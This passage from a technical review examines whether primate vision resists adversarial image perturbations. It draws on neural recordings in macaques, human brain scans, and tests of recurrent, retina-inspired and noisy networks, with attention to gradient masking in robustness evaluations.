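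s_i(x, ε) = the largest |r_i(x) − r_i(x + δ)| for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The normalised sensitivity is this value averaged over images and divided by σ_i, the standard deviation of the site's responses to many clean images. If a site's responses to clean images have a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second, and the worst perturbations shift those responses by 20 spikes per second on average, its normalised sensitivity is 0.5.

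In a standard ResNet-50, attacks moved the units of the last layer before the output by more than ten times their normal spread. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive. But units in two networks adversarially trained with a budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. Sensitivity rose with the budget at every site, and at three sites examined more closely, it also rose for most individual photographs.

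The measured sensitivity of the neurons is a lower bound. Guo and colleagues used white-box attacks on the artificial units and kept the best of 100 attempts, but they used an imperfect model to design the attacks on neurons. They also averaged the changes in firing cautiously. Firing varies between showings of the same image, so averaging the absolute differences would exaggerate the sensitivity. The team instead counted a change as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. The noise then tends to cancel, and wrong predictions lower the estimate. Better attacks could therefore only shrink IT's advantage in robustness over the standard network.

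The team also tested how stable a site's preferences are. For 17 sites, they found the categories of photograph that made the site fire most and least, then perturbed photographs from the least preferred category to increase its firing. One site responded weakly to dogs, but changing dog photographs by 2.5, or 1.6 brightness levels per value, raised its firing to the level of its preferred category. The average change needed across sites was 4.0. At a budget of 10, the perturbed photographs drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred categories, but they usually still didn't look like the preferred category.

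### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could see the perturbations. Fifty people online saw two images in quick succession, each for 100 milliseconds, and said whether they were identical. With a change of 1, they were right on 51% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right on 97.4% of trials when the two images were obviously different, which shows that they were paying attention.

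Neurons late in the visual pathway react to changes that people can't reliably detect, while perception seems stable. This is puzzling, but less so because the neural and perceptual results come from different species and partly from different perturbation sizes. People missed changes of size 1, but it took changes of 2.5 to 4 to give a non-preferred image a preferred response. People also saw each image only briefly. Still, the neural sites did respond to changes of size 1, so part of the puzzle remains.

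Guo and colleagues offer two possible answers. One, the sceptical account, is that object recognition in primates isn't robust. They suggest testing this by running the same kind of daily loop on people's answers. In the experiment on naming animals, people began to choose the attacker's category only at budgets of about 9, well above the 4 that could reverse a site's preference. But the network used to make those images was never trained on data from the people who viewed them, so a weaker attack may explain some of the gap.

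The other answer is that something corrects the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area that reads out what the object is. This would favour the priors account if the correction depends on what objects normally look like, and the recurrence account if it takes further rounds of processing. But it may require neither, because simply adding up the activity of many sites would dilute most attacks on one site. Suppose a decision depends on the sum of 1,000 independent sites with equal standard deviations. The sum has a standard deviation about 32 times that of one site, so shifting one site by one standard deviation moves the sum by only about 3% of the sum's standard deviation.

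But addition can't fully explain why people do better under attack, if they do. Adversarially trained networks also combine many units, and an attacker who targets the final decision can push many of them at once. Their units are about as robust as the IT sites, yet the networks still make many mistakes under attack. The brain's read-out would also have to differ from a network's in some other way.

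IT responded to a change of 1, which suggests that the eye and early visual cortex do not remove every faint perturbation. However, the team designed these perturbations using a model of the same neurons they recorded, which favours patterns that survive early processing. Filtering may still remove much of a perturbation designed using a standard network, and may explain part of the tenfold difference in sensitivity.

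### Steering a group of neurons

A perturbation that fools an observer presumably has to change the activity of many neurons in a coordinated way. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with groups of about ten IT sites in three macaques. They recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs on one day, fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to those responses overnight, and showed perturbed versions of new photographs the next day.

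Each perturbation had a target direction u, a unit vector that set how much each site should change relative to the others. If Δ is the vector of changes that occurred, the intended effect is Δ · u, and the side effect is the size of the part of Δ perpendicular to u, adjusted for the number of sites. Both effects are in units of σ, the natural spread of responses. A site's range from weakest to strongest response is about 4σ.

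The intended effect was typically 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the side effect on a single image. When the target was one site out of seven, the perturbations raised activity at three different target sites by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ and left the other sites mostly unchanged. The first of these target sites normally fired between 54 and 294 times per second, and the perturbed images raised its rate to 514 on average.

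The method also worked on sequences of eight views of a scene, shown for about 180 milliseconds each to imitate eye movements. The intended effect was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ for separate images. Eye movements therefore don't by themselves protect IT, at least if the attacker computes a new perturbation for each view. In an ordinary perturbed photograph, the perturbation stays the same wherever the eye looks.

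The model consistently predicted larger effects than the neurons showed. The team simulated this gap by using the network in place of the monkey and fitting a second copy to its responses. Even when the copy was fitted on a huge number of images, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was only about a fifth of what it predicted. A model can therefore miss most of the precision possible in a system almost identical to it, which is a reason to treat the precision measured in neurons as a lower bound.

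Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues describe their perturbations as nearly imperceptible and suggest another explanation. The code in IT may be degenerate, meaning that many different states of activity correspond to much the same percept. If a later area reads out an object by a weighted sum w · r of the activities r, a change Δ shifts the result by w · Δ, which is zero whenever Δ is at right angles to w. IT has roughly 10 million neurons, so its activity could change a lot without affecting object recognition. In that case the brain would have nothing to correct, and neither priors nor recurrence would explain why people resist the perturbations.

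This is a good hypothesis, but they didn't test it. They judged the perturbations "nearly imperceptible" by looking at the images themselves, and didn't measure what the monkeys or any people saw. Their attack also limited side effects on the other sites instead of the size of the pixel changes, so we can learn little from these results about what an attack can do with a small fixed budget for pixel changes.

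### What the recording window shows about recurrence

Both teams counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. This window covers the first wave of activity to reach IT, and probably some recurrent activity as well, since feedback in the visual system can begin within about 100 milliseconds. A single count combines the two. If the perturbation had its full effect for the first 40 milliseconds and recurrence then halved it for the other 60, the measured effect would be 70% of the full effect, the same as if it had stayed at 70% throughout with no correction.

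The recordings therefore show that whatever recurrent processing happens in this window doesn't remove the effect. They can't show whether that processing, or later activity, reduces it. Counting earlier and later spikes separately could show whether IT recovers within the window, but it wouldn't detect a correction in another area.

### Why the choice of network matters

Neither team modeled the neurons with a standard network. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one as models of face-selective parts of IT in two macaques. Both networks predicted the responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from versions that should suppress a site's firing to versions that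 should enhance it, and tested the next day whether the firing changed as predicted.

| Network that guided the changes | First monkey, mean correlation | Second monkey, mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |

These averages come from only five sites per monkey. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a similar pattern with ten networks and five macaques, in the earlier areas V3 and V4 as well as IT. Adversarially trained networks produced changes that looked more like shapes, while changes from the other networks looked more like textures. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince's group that also found stronger control with adversarially trained networks. They add that a partial match between network and brain would be enough to produce stronger control, so the result doesn't show that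 the two divide images into categories the same way.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict neurons' responses well but control them badly. Natural images vary a lot in their coarse structure but very little in their finest detail, so a model fitted to them can give fine detail the wrong weight and still predict responses to natural images well.

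For example, suppose a neuron responds to a coarse feature with weight 1 and does not respond to a fine one. The coarse feature varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 1, and the fine one with 0.01. If the fitted model wrongly gives the fine feature a weight of 5, its predictions for photographs are typically off by only 0.05. But an attack of length 1 is proportional to the model's weights, so it changes almost only the fine feature. The model predicts that the neuron's response will change by 5.1, but it changes by only 0.2.

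Something similar may happen when a person sees a perturbation made for a standard network. Most of the change would be in fine patterns that the visual system hardly responds to, so the person would look robust because the perturbation had barely changed their neural responses. Part of that insensitivity could come from filtering in the eye or early cortex. It could also come from learning, since Wang and colleagues assume that neurons are tuned mainly to the ways natural images vary, which would be a visual prior in the broad sense used here. The link between adversarial training and the brain also extends to hearing. *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026) found that an adversarially trained network predicted responses in human auditory cortex much better than a standard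 one on specially synthesised sounds, though the difference disappeared on natural sounds.

The fragility of standard networks also limits what we can conclude from models alone. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted networks to existing brain scans of four people and attacked the fitted models with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 5. In models based on standard networks, tiny changes to a photograph of a face could push the predicted response of a face-selective area far outside its normal range. Predictions from adversarially trained networks changed much less. Nobody scanned people looking at the perturbed images, so the large changes were measured only in the models. The monkey recordings suggest that the responses of real neurons would change much less.

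### Brain scans of people viewing adversarial images

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks and the Human Brain*, scanned people's brains while they viewed adversarial images. The team made two further images for each of 40 photographs. One was the photograph with enough noise added to make AlexNet mislabel it. The other looked like meaningless noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the original photograph's label with more than 99% confidence. Three people, one of them a member of the team, saw each image for two seconds at a time.

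In each of five visual areas, from V1 to the object-selective lateral occipital cortex, the team measured how much the brain's responses to the two images in every pair among the 40 differed, which gave a 40-by-40 table for each type of image. In all five areas, the table for the perturbed photographs correlated much more strongly with the table for the originals than the table for the noise images did, so brain activity agreed with what people saw.

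AlexNet's internal representations did not agree with its labels. In its first seven layers, the noise images matched the originals no better than the perturbed photographs did. The noise images matched better only in the eighth layer, which produces the label. The network grouped the images much as the brain did through the first seven layers and differed from it only in the eighth.

However, the scans are weak evidence about resistance to perturbations. A perturbed photograph is almost the same image as the original, so V1 should respond similarly to both. The tables also describe the broad arrangement of 40 images, so they could easily miss a small shift toward the wrong category, the kind that changed AlexNet's labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people avoid the network's mistakes by combining prior experience with the evidence in the image, and that networks need more feedback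 connections. Their experiment doesn't test either idea, because this type of brain scan is too slow to separate the first pass of visual processing from the feedback that follows it.

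## Networks with recurrent and feedback connections

The monkey recordings don't show whether recurrent activity repairs the damage that a perturbation does to the brain's first pass. Researchers can also study this question by adding recurrent connections to an artificial network and attacking it. Several teams have found that such networks resist perturbations better than feedforward ones. The gains are modest, though, and may be partly because the attacks worked badly on recurrent networks.

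### Late answers in inferior temporal cortex

The evidence that primates need recurrence comes from images that are difficult but not adversarial. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, found hundreds of "challenge" images on which primates did better than feedforward networks, and compared them with control images that primates recognised equally well. In IT, activity that was good enough to identify the object emerged about 30 milliseconds later for the challenge images than for the control images.

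Feedforward networks also predicted the late activity poorly. Their top layers accounted for about half of the variation in IT's first responses, but less than 20% of the variation in its responses between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when the answers to many challenge images emerged.

This doesn't show that recurrence protects against adversarial perturbations. In a challenge image, the right answer is slow to emerge. With a perturbed photograph, a standard network reaches a wrong answer on its only pass, although the evidence for the right one is still clearly visible. A circuit that builds up weak evidence might help with challenge images without helping with perturbed ones, or might even make errors on perturbed images worse by amplifying the wrong answer.

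Guo and colleagues stopped counting spikes at 170 milliseconds, so their counts cover less than half of the late period. If IT corrects perturbed images as late as it resolves challenge images, the counts would have missed most of the correction.

### A network that checks its answer against the image

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built a network that generates what it should be seeing if its answer is right, and then revises both. It works as follows:

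1. The first few layers turn the image into a set of features, h. The remaining layers classify h in one ordinary pass, which gives a score for each category. The network also stores which units switched on and, where a layer kept only the largest value in a small area, where that value was. Call these settings z.
2. The feedback pathway starts from the scores and z and runs the same connections backwards. This generates g, the features that would fit those scores.
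3. The network moves h a fraction η of the way towards g, so the new h is h + η(g − h). It adjusts the later layers in the same way.
4. It classifies the new h. This time a unit passes on its signal only if the signal has the same sign as the feedback. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

The aim is self-consistency, a state in which the category, the settings and the features are each the most probable given the other two. But the network stops after a fixed number of rounds, and the main experiments used only one or two. With η at 0.1, two rounds would move h only 19% of the way to g if g did not change, so the network may stop well before its answer and its features agree.

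The connection to Bayes' rule is exact under some assumptions. Suppose the network generates whole images, all of the same length, and every category is equally common. If g_y is the image it generates for category y and x is the actual image, then

log p(y | x, z) = (g_y · x)/σ² + r(y, z) + constant,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and r measures how well the settings fit the category. A category therefore scores well if the image generated for it overlaps with the image on the screen. Here p(y), the prior in the narrow sense, is flat, and everything the network assumes about images is in the likelihood.

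If an attack has raised the score for "shirt", the feedback in this design will generate something more like a shirt, which could reinforce the mistake. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by feeding back the scores for all categories instead of only the highest-scoring one. The settings z also keep a good deal of detail from the actual image.

They first trained a small version on pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. It resisted attacks better than the same network without feedback, although neither had seen a perturbed image in training. They then trained both kinds of network on adversarial examples and tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

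| Attack | Feedforward network | Network with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% |
| Gradient attack on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% |
| Gradient attack on the whole loop | 42.31% | 49.35% |
| Gradient-free attack on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% |
| Gradient-free attack on the whole loop | 66.61% | 51.46% |
| Transfer attack from the feedforward network | not tested | 66.19% |

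Feedback added 6.6 points under the most damaging attack on each network. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 (about 26 brightness levels), it added between 1.3 and 2.5 points to a score of 77.1%, depending on how the researchers read out the answer. Adversarial training alone added far more, roughly 40 points, since the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested got nothing right at the CIFAR-10 budget.

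Even the 6.6-point gain may not come from the feedback loop. Huang and colleagues also trained their network to make the features it generated from each perturbed image match those of the clean original. The feedforward network had no comparable training target, and might have gained as much with one.

### When an attack's gradients fail

A gradient attack works only if the gradient indicates how to change the image to cause an error. Suppose a network rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which pixels to change. But a change of 8 levels can alter the rounded value, and an attacker can work out which pixels to change by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation. This false appearance of robustness is called gradient masking. Huang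 and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on it by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who warn in their title of "a false sense of security".

Comparing attacks can reveal gradient masking. An attacker who can see the whole system should do at least as much damage as one who sees only part of it or none. An attack that only compares outputs for slightly different inputs, without using gradients, should normally do less damage than one that follows the gradient. Results that break either pattern suggest masking.

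Recurrent networks are prone to gradient masking because the attacker has to compute gradients back through every round. Huang and colleagues also had to approximate the gradient where the feedback changes sign, because their network's units change behaviour abruptly there. They report that, for these reasons, attacking the whole loop was often less effective than attacking the first pass. As a precaution, they also used the gradient-free and transfer attacks and judged each network by its lowest score.

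Those extra attacks suggest that the problem remained. On the feedforward network, the gradient attack was far stronger, leaving 42% correct compared with 67% for the gradient-free attack. On the whole loop, the two were nearly equal, at 49% for the gradient attack and 51% for the gradient-free one. If the gradient attack had kept its 24-point advantage, the network with feedback would have scored about 27%, well below its control. This is only a rough extrapolation, since the advantage could differ between networks, but it shows how much a weak attack could overstate robustness.

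The evidence is clearer for one variant of the network, which sent feedback down to an earlier layer and averaged its answers over all rounds. The gradient attack on the whole loop, which had full access to the network, left 67.4% of images correctly classified. Perturbations copied from the feedforward network required no such access but were more effective, leaving 64.9% correct. The attack on the first pass was the most effective, leaving 45.6% correct.

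If an attacker can't see the intermediate answers, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring versions that do well against the whole-loop attack. That would be reasonable if the attack were strong, but it isn't, so the advice may favour the versions whose gradients are hardest to use.

### Competition within a stage

Feedback from later stages is only one kind of recurrence. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020), Paiton, Frye and colleagues studied lateral inhibition between units of the same stage. Their network describes an image s as a sum of learned features Φ_i with strengths a_i, and looks for the strengths that minimise

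½‖s − Σ a_i Φ_i‖² + λ Σ a_i, with no a_i below zero.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. The second is a visual prior, since it amounts to assuming that only a few features are present at once.

The network finds these strengths step by step. Each unit k has an internal state u_k, which changes until it settles at

u_k = Φ_k · s − Σ (Φ_k · Φ_n) a_n, summed over all other units n.

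The unit's output a_k is u_k − λ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The better a unit's feature matches the image, the higher its u_k, but every active unit with a similar feature lowers it.

As an example, suppose two features of length 1 overlap by 0.6, the image consists of the first feature alone, and λ = 0.1. In a feedforward layer with the same threshold, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.5, although the second feature isn't in the image. With competition, the first unit still outputs 0.9, but it reduces the second unit's input from 0.6 to 0.06, which is below the threshold, so the second unit outputs 0. If an attacker adds a tenth of the second feature to the image, the second unit's output rises by 0.1 in the feedforward layer and by less than 0.04 with competition.

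This is relevant to the superposition account, which holds that networks are vulnerable because overlapping features interfere. If an image is a sum of features, then Φ_k · s is the true strength of feature k plus the interference from all the others, and lateral inhibition subtracts exactly that interference. Lateral inhibition is common in the visual system, so if superposition causes much of the vulnerability of standard networks, this inhibition could be part of why people don't share that vulnerability. Paiton and colleagues did not test this possibility.

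They tested the network's resistance on handwritten digits and on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The control was a feedforward network with the same number of trainable connections and similar accuracy, and they also matched how well each network's confidence reflected its accuracy. They attacked each network until it was 90% confident in a randomly chosen wrong category, then measured the size of the change to the image. With two-layer networks, fooling the competitive network took a larger change in all comparisons but one. The advantage shrank on the photographs and with deeper classifiers. On the digits, the perturbation often looked like part of the target digit.

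Paiton and colleagues ran the attack on the competitive network itself, so it was better adapted to the defence than a transfer attack would have been. The attack had no limit on perturbation size and stopped only when it succeeded, so the gradients can't have failed completely. They could still have misdirected the attack, making the perturbation larger than necessary. A silent unit gives no gradient because a small change in its input leaves it silent, whereas the control network's units always passed on a little of their signal. The perturbations resembled digits, which is some evidence that the gradients did not badly misdirect the attack. Paiton and colleagues expect gradient-free attacks to give the same result but did not try them, and they did not compare their network with adversarial training.

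### Feedback as prediction and correction

In predictive coding, each stage likewise sends the stage below a prediction of that stage's activity. Both stages then revise their estimates until little prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual activity, remains. Rao and Ballard's 1999 version is a form of Bayesian inference in which every quantity has a bell-curve distribution. Huang and colleagues' loop extends the idea to image classifiers.

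In *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*, Kim, Rego and colleagues combined prediction errors with lateral competition. Photographs passed through a simulated retina and then a sparse coding network with several stages. Prediction errors from later stages inhibited earlier-stage units that did not fit the higher-level description, and excitatory feedback strengthened the units that did. An ordinary ResNet-50 then classified the result. The team added these parts one at a time and tested them on 1,000 photographs.

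| Processing before ResNet-50 | Clean photographs | Perturbed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 9.5% |
| Simulated retina | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Retina and lateral competition | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| Retina, lateral competition and feedback | 48.2% | 35.7% |

Lateral competition raised accuracy on the perturbed photographs by 5.2 points. Feedback raised it by another 0.3 points, or three photographs. A more lenient measure counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the network's top five. By that measure, feedback lowered accuracy from 67.7% to 65.4%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that feedback had no significant effect on these scores, yet they conclude that it is fundamental to human perception. Their results don't support that conclusion, though it may be true.

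The attack was also the weakest used in the three studies. The team computed the perturbations on ResNet-50 alone and then put the new stages in front of it, so the attack did not take the defence into account. They compared the defence with simple methods such as blurring and compression, the best of which reached 25.3%, but not with an adversarially trained network.

In a demonstration with handwritten digits, feedback pulled an ambiguous digit towards the closest learned form when the network had more time. But when the researchers switched on the units for "5" by hand and turned up the feedback, the network's picture of a different digit drifted towards a 5.

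The recurrent network in *Brain-like combination of feedforward and recurrent network components achieves prototype extraction* (2022) has the same strength and weakness. Over 20 rounds, it pulls each handwritten digit towards one of the typical digits, or prototypes, it has learned. On distorted digits, it was more accurate than its own feedforward stage at every level of distortion except the mildest, though it did worse on three of the nine types of distortion. It also turned a 9 with an open loop into a 4. The study didn't test adversarial attacks, but an attacker would look for such borderline cases, where a small change sends the digit to the wrong prototype and every further round reinforces the error.

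### Extra computation, or a means of applying a prior

If a recurrent network is more robust, the reason may simply be that it does more computation by running the same connections several times. Alternatively, its recurrent signals may carry knowledge about images that corrects its first answer. Only the second explanation would support the view that priors make people robust.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that recurrence is useful in both ways. For computation, they describe a recurrent network that stops once it is confident enough, so it spends more time on harder images. When it was adjusted to use as many operations on average as any one of three feedforward networks, it was about as accurate as that network. One recurrent network could therefore replace all three, which would be an advantage for an animal, but it was no more efficient than they were.

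A recurrent network can be unrolled into a deeper feedforward one, which makes it hard to attribute any benefit to recurrence itself. With two rounds of feedback, Huang and colleagues' network makes three forward passes and two backward passes through most of its layers, while its control makes a single pass. Unrolled, the network is several times as deep as the control and reuses the same connections. To show that the content of the feedback matters, they would have needed a control of equal depth without a generative model.

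The late activity in IT is ambiguous in the same way. Kar and colleagues found that very deep feedforward networks and shallower recurrent networks both predicted it better than ordinary feedforward networks did. They conclude that extra processing steps and recurrence may be functionally equivalent. Even if the brain gets its extra steps from recurrence, those steps need not apply a prior.

*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, a larger comparison from 2025, also points towards computation. It tested 15 networks on objects that were partly hidden, cluttered or scrambled, the conditions in which recurrence should help most. Some of the networks were recurrent, and others were feedforward but made deeper to match the recurrent ones in size. Larger networks were more accurate, and recurrence gave no further advantage. Among the recurrent networks, the larger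 ones matched people's confusions between categories less well. None of the images was adversarial, so the study doesn't rule out a special benefit of recurrence against perturbations, but it removes one reason to expect it.

More computation at test time did help Huang and colleagues' clothing network. After training with five rounds, it corrected more of its errors the longer it ran, and the benefit was greater for larger perturbations. However, the researchers computed those perturbations on the first pass, so the attack was not designed to counter the later rounds. The test is a fair model of how people respond to perturbations made for a network, but it provides little evidence of how robust the network would be to an attack aimed at its final answer.

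Feedback most clearly carries a prior when it conveys an expectation about the present situation, such as whose face will appear at the door. But van Bergen and Kriegeskorte note that even this needs only one sweep down and one sweep up, which is easy to unroll into a feedforward network. Such expectations also have little to do with the perturbation experiments, in which people saw a series of unrelated photographs and could expect only the categories in the task.

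That leaves the repeated checking of an interpretation against the image. Sparse coding is a simple example that combines the two roles of recurrence. The learned features and the assumption that few are present make up the prior, and the repeated inhibition applies it. Paiton and colleagues concede that a feedforward network with enough layers could compute the same result. But they argue that ordinary training does not specifically encourage this, whereas a network with built-in lateral inhibition does it from the start.

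## The eye and early visual cortex as filters

If the eye or V1 filters out most of a perturbation, people may not need repeated processing or knowledge of objects to resist it, because such a filter works the same way whatever the image shows.

A filter works best against perturbations designed without taking it into account. Suppose a perturbation has length 2, with 80% of its squared length in fine detail and 20% in coarse detail. If a filter lets through 10% of the strength of fine detail and 90% of that of coarse detail, the perturbation's length falls to 0.82, a reduction of almost 60%. An attacker who knows about the filter can put the whole perturbation into coarse detail, so that its length only falls to 1.8. Most of the perturbations that people have seen were designed for networks without such a filter, so filtering could protect people from those perturbations but still leave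 them vulnerable to a better-designed attack.

### What the centre of the eye can resolve

Cones, the eye's daylight receptors, are packed most densely at the centre of gaze. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) puts the cone spacing there at about 27 seconds of arc, which closely matches the finest stripes that the eye's optics transmit, about 60 cycles per degree.

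The images in perturbation experiments are much coarser than this limit. A 224-pixel image can show at most 112 cycles across its width, or about 19 cycles per degree at the 6-degree width used in the experiment on naming animals. Optical blur therefore can't erase the perturbation at the centre of gaze. The eye could still miss fine stripes if their contrast is too low or if they fall away from the centre of gaze, where the cones are farther apart.

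### Uneven sampling and several glances

Vuyyuru and colleagues tested whether copying this uneven spacing makes a network more robust. Their "retinal" network resamples each photograph densely around one point and more sparsely farther out. It repeats this for five points (the four corners and the middle) and averages the scores. A second, "cortical" network imitates the range of sizes that V1 neurons cover at each location. It takes four crops around each point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes them all to 40 pixels and processes each in its own branch.

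The attacks were white-box, with gradients passing through the resampling. For ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.02 (about 5 brightness levels), both designs usually beat the best control, by up to about 30 percentage points. At larger budgets they made no significant difference. On CIFAR-10, both did worse than an adversarially trained network, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero at a budget of 0.05. The retinal network lost almost no accuracy on clean photographs. The gains passed the usual checks for gradient masking; for example, attacks with up to 1,000 steps did little more damage than attacks with five.

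The control experiments cast doubt on filtering as the source of these gains. When the team shrank regions of the photograph evenly and enlarged them again, which discards fine detail everywhere, the network became less robust than the best control. Blurring helped only a little. Vuyyuru and colleagues speculate that training with uneven sampling teaches the network to use larger features, which perturbations affect less. If so, sampling an image as the eye does protects the network by changing what it learns, rather than by filtering out the perturbation.

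In other studies, the network selects where to look. Kiritani and Ono (2020), in *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust against Adversarial Attacks*, combined this with sampling that grows sparser away from the centre of gaze, and report that their model defends against both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human Eyes Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises*, used one network to guide the gaze and another to recognise the object from several glances. They found that retina-like sampling improved robustness and that further glances could correct an error. They attribute the robustness to the combination of sampling, eye movements and recurrence.

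Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, tested repeated glances without retinal sampling. Their network processes the whole photograph once at full resolution. A recurrent controller then selects parts of the result over 2 to 16 steps, using what it has gathered so far to make each selection. The researchers adversarially trained this network and a feedforward ResNet-152, and attacked both with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 16/255 that pushed each photograph towards a random wrong category.

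After 1,000 attack steps, the feedforward network classified 29.5% of photographs correctly, compared with 34.0% for the network with two glances, 38.0% with four and 38.7% with sixteen. Most of the benefit came from the first few glances. Under an untargeted attack of the same size, a more heavily trained version with sixteen glances scored 9.8%, and ResNet-152 scored 6.3%. Zoran and colleagues caution that gradient attacks may not be the best way to attack a sequential network, so these scores may overstate its robustness.

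Glances also created a new weakness for the attacker to exploit. In one perturbed photograph of a bird, branches that faintly resembled a bloodhound drew part of the network's attention away from the bird, and the network classified the image as "bloodhound".

People don't need several glances to resist adversarial perturbations. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, they saw each image for only about 63 milliseconds and still did far better than standard networks. Uneven sampling within a single glance could have contributed to their resistance.

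### Electrical coupling between receptors

Neighbouring receptors in the retina exchange current through gap junctions, which are channels that connect cells directly. The current into a cell from a neighbour is g(V_j − V), where V is the cell's voltage, V_j is the neighbour's and g is the strength of the connection. This current moves the cell's voltage towards its neighbour's, which smooths out isolated specks.

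In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a grid of such cells, one per pixel, for 300 milliseconds per image. They passed each cell's peak voltage to an ordinary network trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. For some networks, they also added random black and white pixels to the training images. The table gives accuracy under a single-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 (4 levels) and a 30-step attack with a budget of 0.03 (8 levels).

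| Network behind the filter | One step | 30 steps | One step, noisy training | 30 steps, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.94% | 47.52% | 75.71% | 83.09% |
| VGG19 | 70.89% | 68.41% | 69.92% | 69.13% |
| Inception V3 | 56.04% | 43.61% | 79.44% | 84.98% |

Under the 30-step attack, simple alternatives such as image compression left only about 10% of photographs correctly classified. But the last two columns are suspicious because, for ResNet-50 and Inception V3, an attack with thirty times as many steps and twice the budget did less damage. This suggests its gradients pointed in the wrong direction.

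Yue and colleagues first computed the perturbations as if the filter were absent. When they rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, the attack succeeded and the filter's advantage disappeared. They argue that the brain may benefit from the same protection because the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. That doesn't follow, since an attacker with a good model of the retina could compute gradients through it whether or not such connections exist.

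The experiment is more useful as a model of the perturbations people have actually faced, which were computed without taking the human retina into account. It makes filtering a plausible reason why people resist those perturbations, but it gives no reason to think that the retina would stop an attack designed with it in mind.

### A model of V1 with random responses

In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues built VOneNet by replacing the first layers of a network with a fixed model of V1, the first cortical stage of vision. The model consists of striped filters, each tuned to edges of one orientation and width, whose outputs vary randomly each time an image is shown. They set the amount of variation using recordings from primates. Without any adversarial training, the network was more robust than a standard one.

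*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) found that the randomness was a key part of this protection. Repeated showings of one photograph produce a cloud of slightly different responses. If a perturbation moves the response by less than the width of the cloud, later layers can't reliably distinguish the perturbed photograph from the clean one. The team trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of responses and found that the sets overlapped more as the perturbation got smaller. An adversarially trained network, which gave the same response to a photograph every time, instead kept the effects of small perturbations small from layer to layer.

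The drawback of randomness is that the clouds of different categories also begin to overlap. In a network for small photographs, more noise steadily lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. In a network for recognising spoken words, accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level.

A perturbation spread over many neurons is also harder for noise to hide. If it shifts each neuron by a fifth of that neuron's noise, an observer of one neuron could tell perturbed from clean 54% of the time, barely above chance. With 100 neurons and independent noise, the best observer would be right 84% of the time. Noise also averages out over time, so it should protect people least when they can look longest. Yet people resist faint perturbations well with unlimited viewing.

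Random responses can also mislead an attacker, since each gradient the attacker computes is partly noise. Averaging the gradient over repeated runs counters this protection. Dapello and colleagues used eight runs per step against the speech network, which reduces the noise by a factor of 2.8. More runs might therefore lower the network's scores further.

The speech network kept some of the benefit of noise even when the team switched the noise off for both the attack and the test, which left the attacker nothing to average. It was still significantly more robust than a network trained without noise, evidently because it had learned to rely on features that noise doesn't easily disrupt. Switching the noise back on increased robustness further. In people, only the learned features and the overlapping responses could matter, because nobody has computed gradients through a person's neurons, so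 there are no gradients for the noise to corrupt.

### Preferring coarse detail

Adversarial training makes networks somewhat more like V1 in the scale of detail they respond to. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, presented networks with patches of stripes in ten widths and recorded which width each unit responded to most strongly. Many units in standard networks responded most strongly to the finest stripes, about 9 cycles per degree if the image spans 6.4 degrees, whereas relatively few cells in macaque V1 do.

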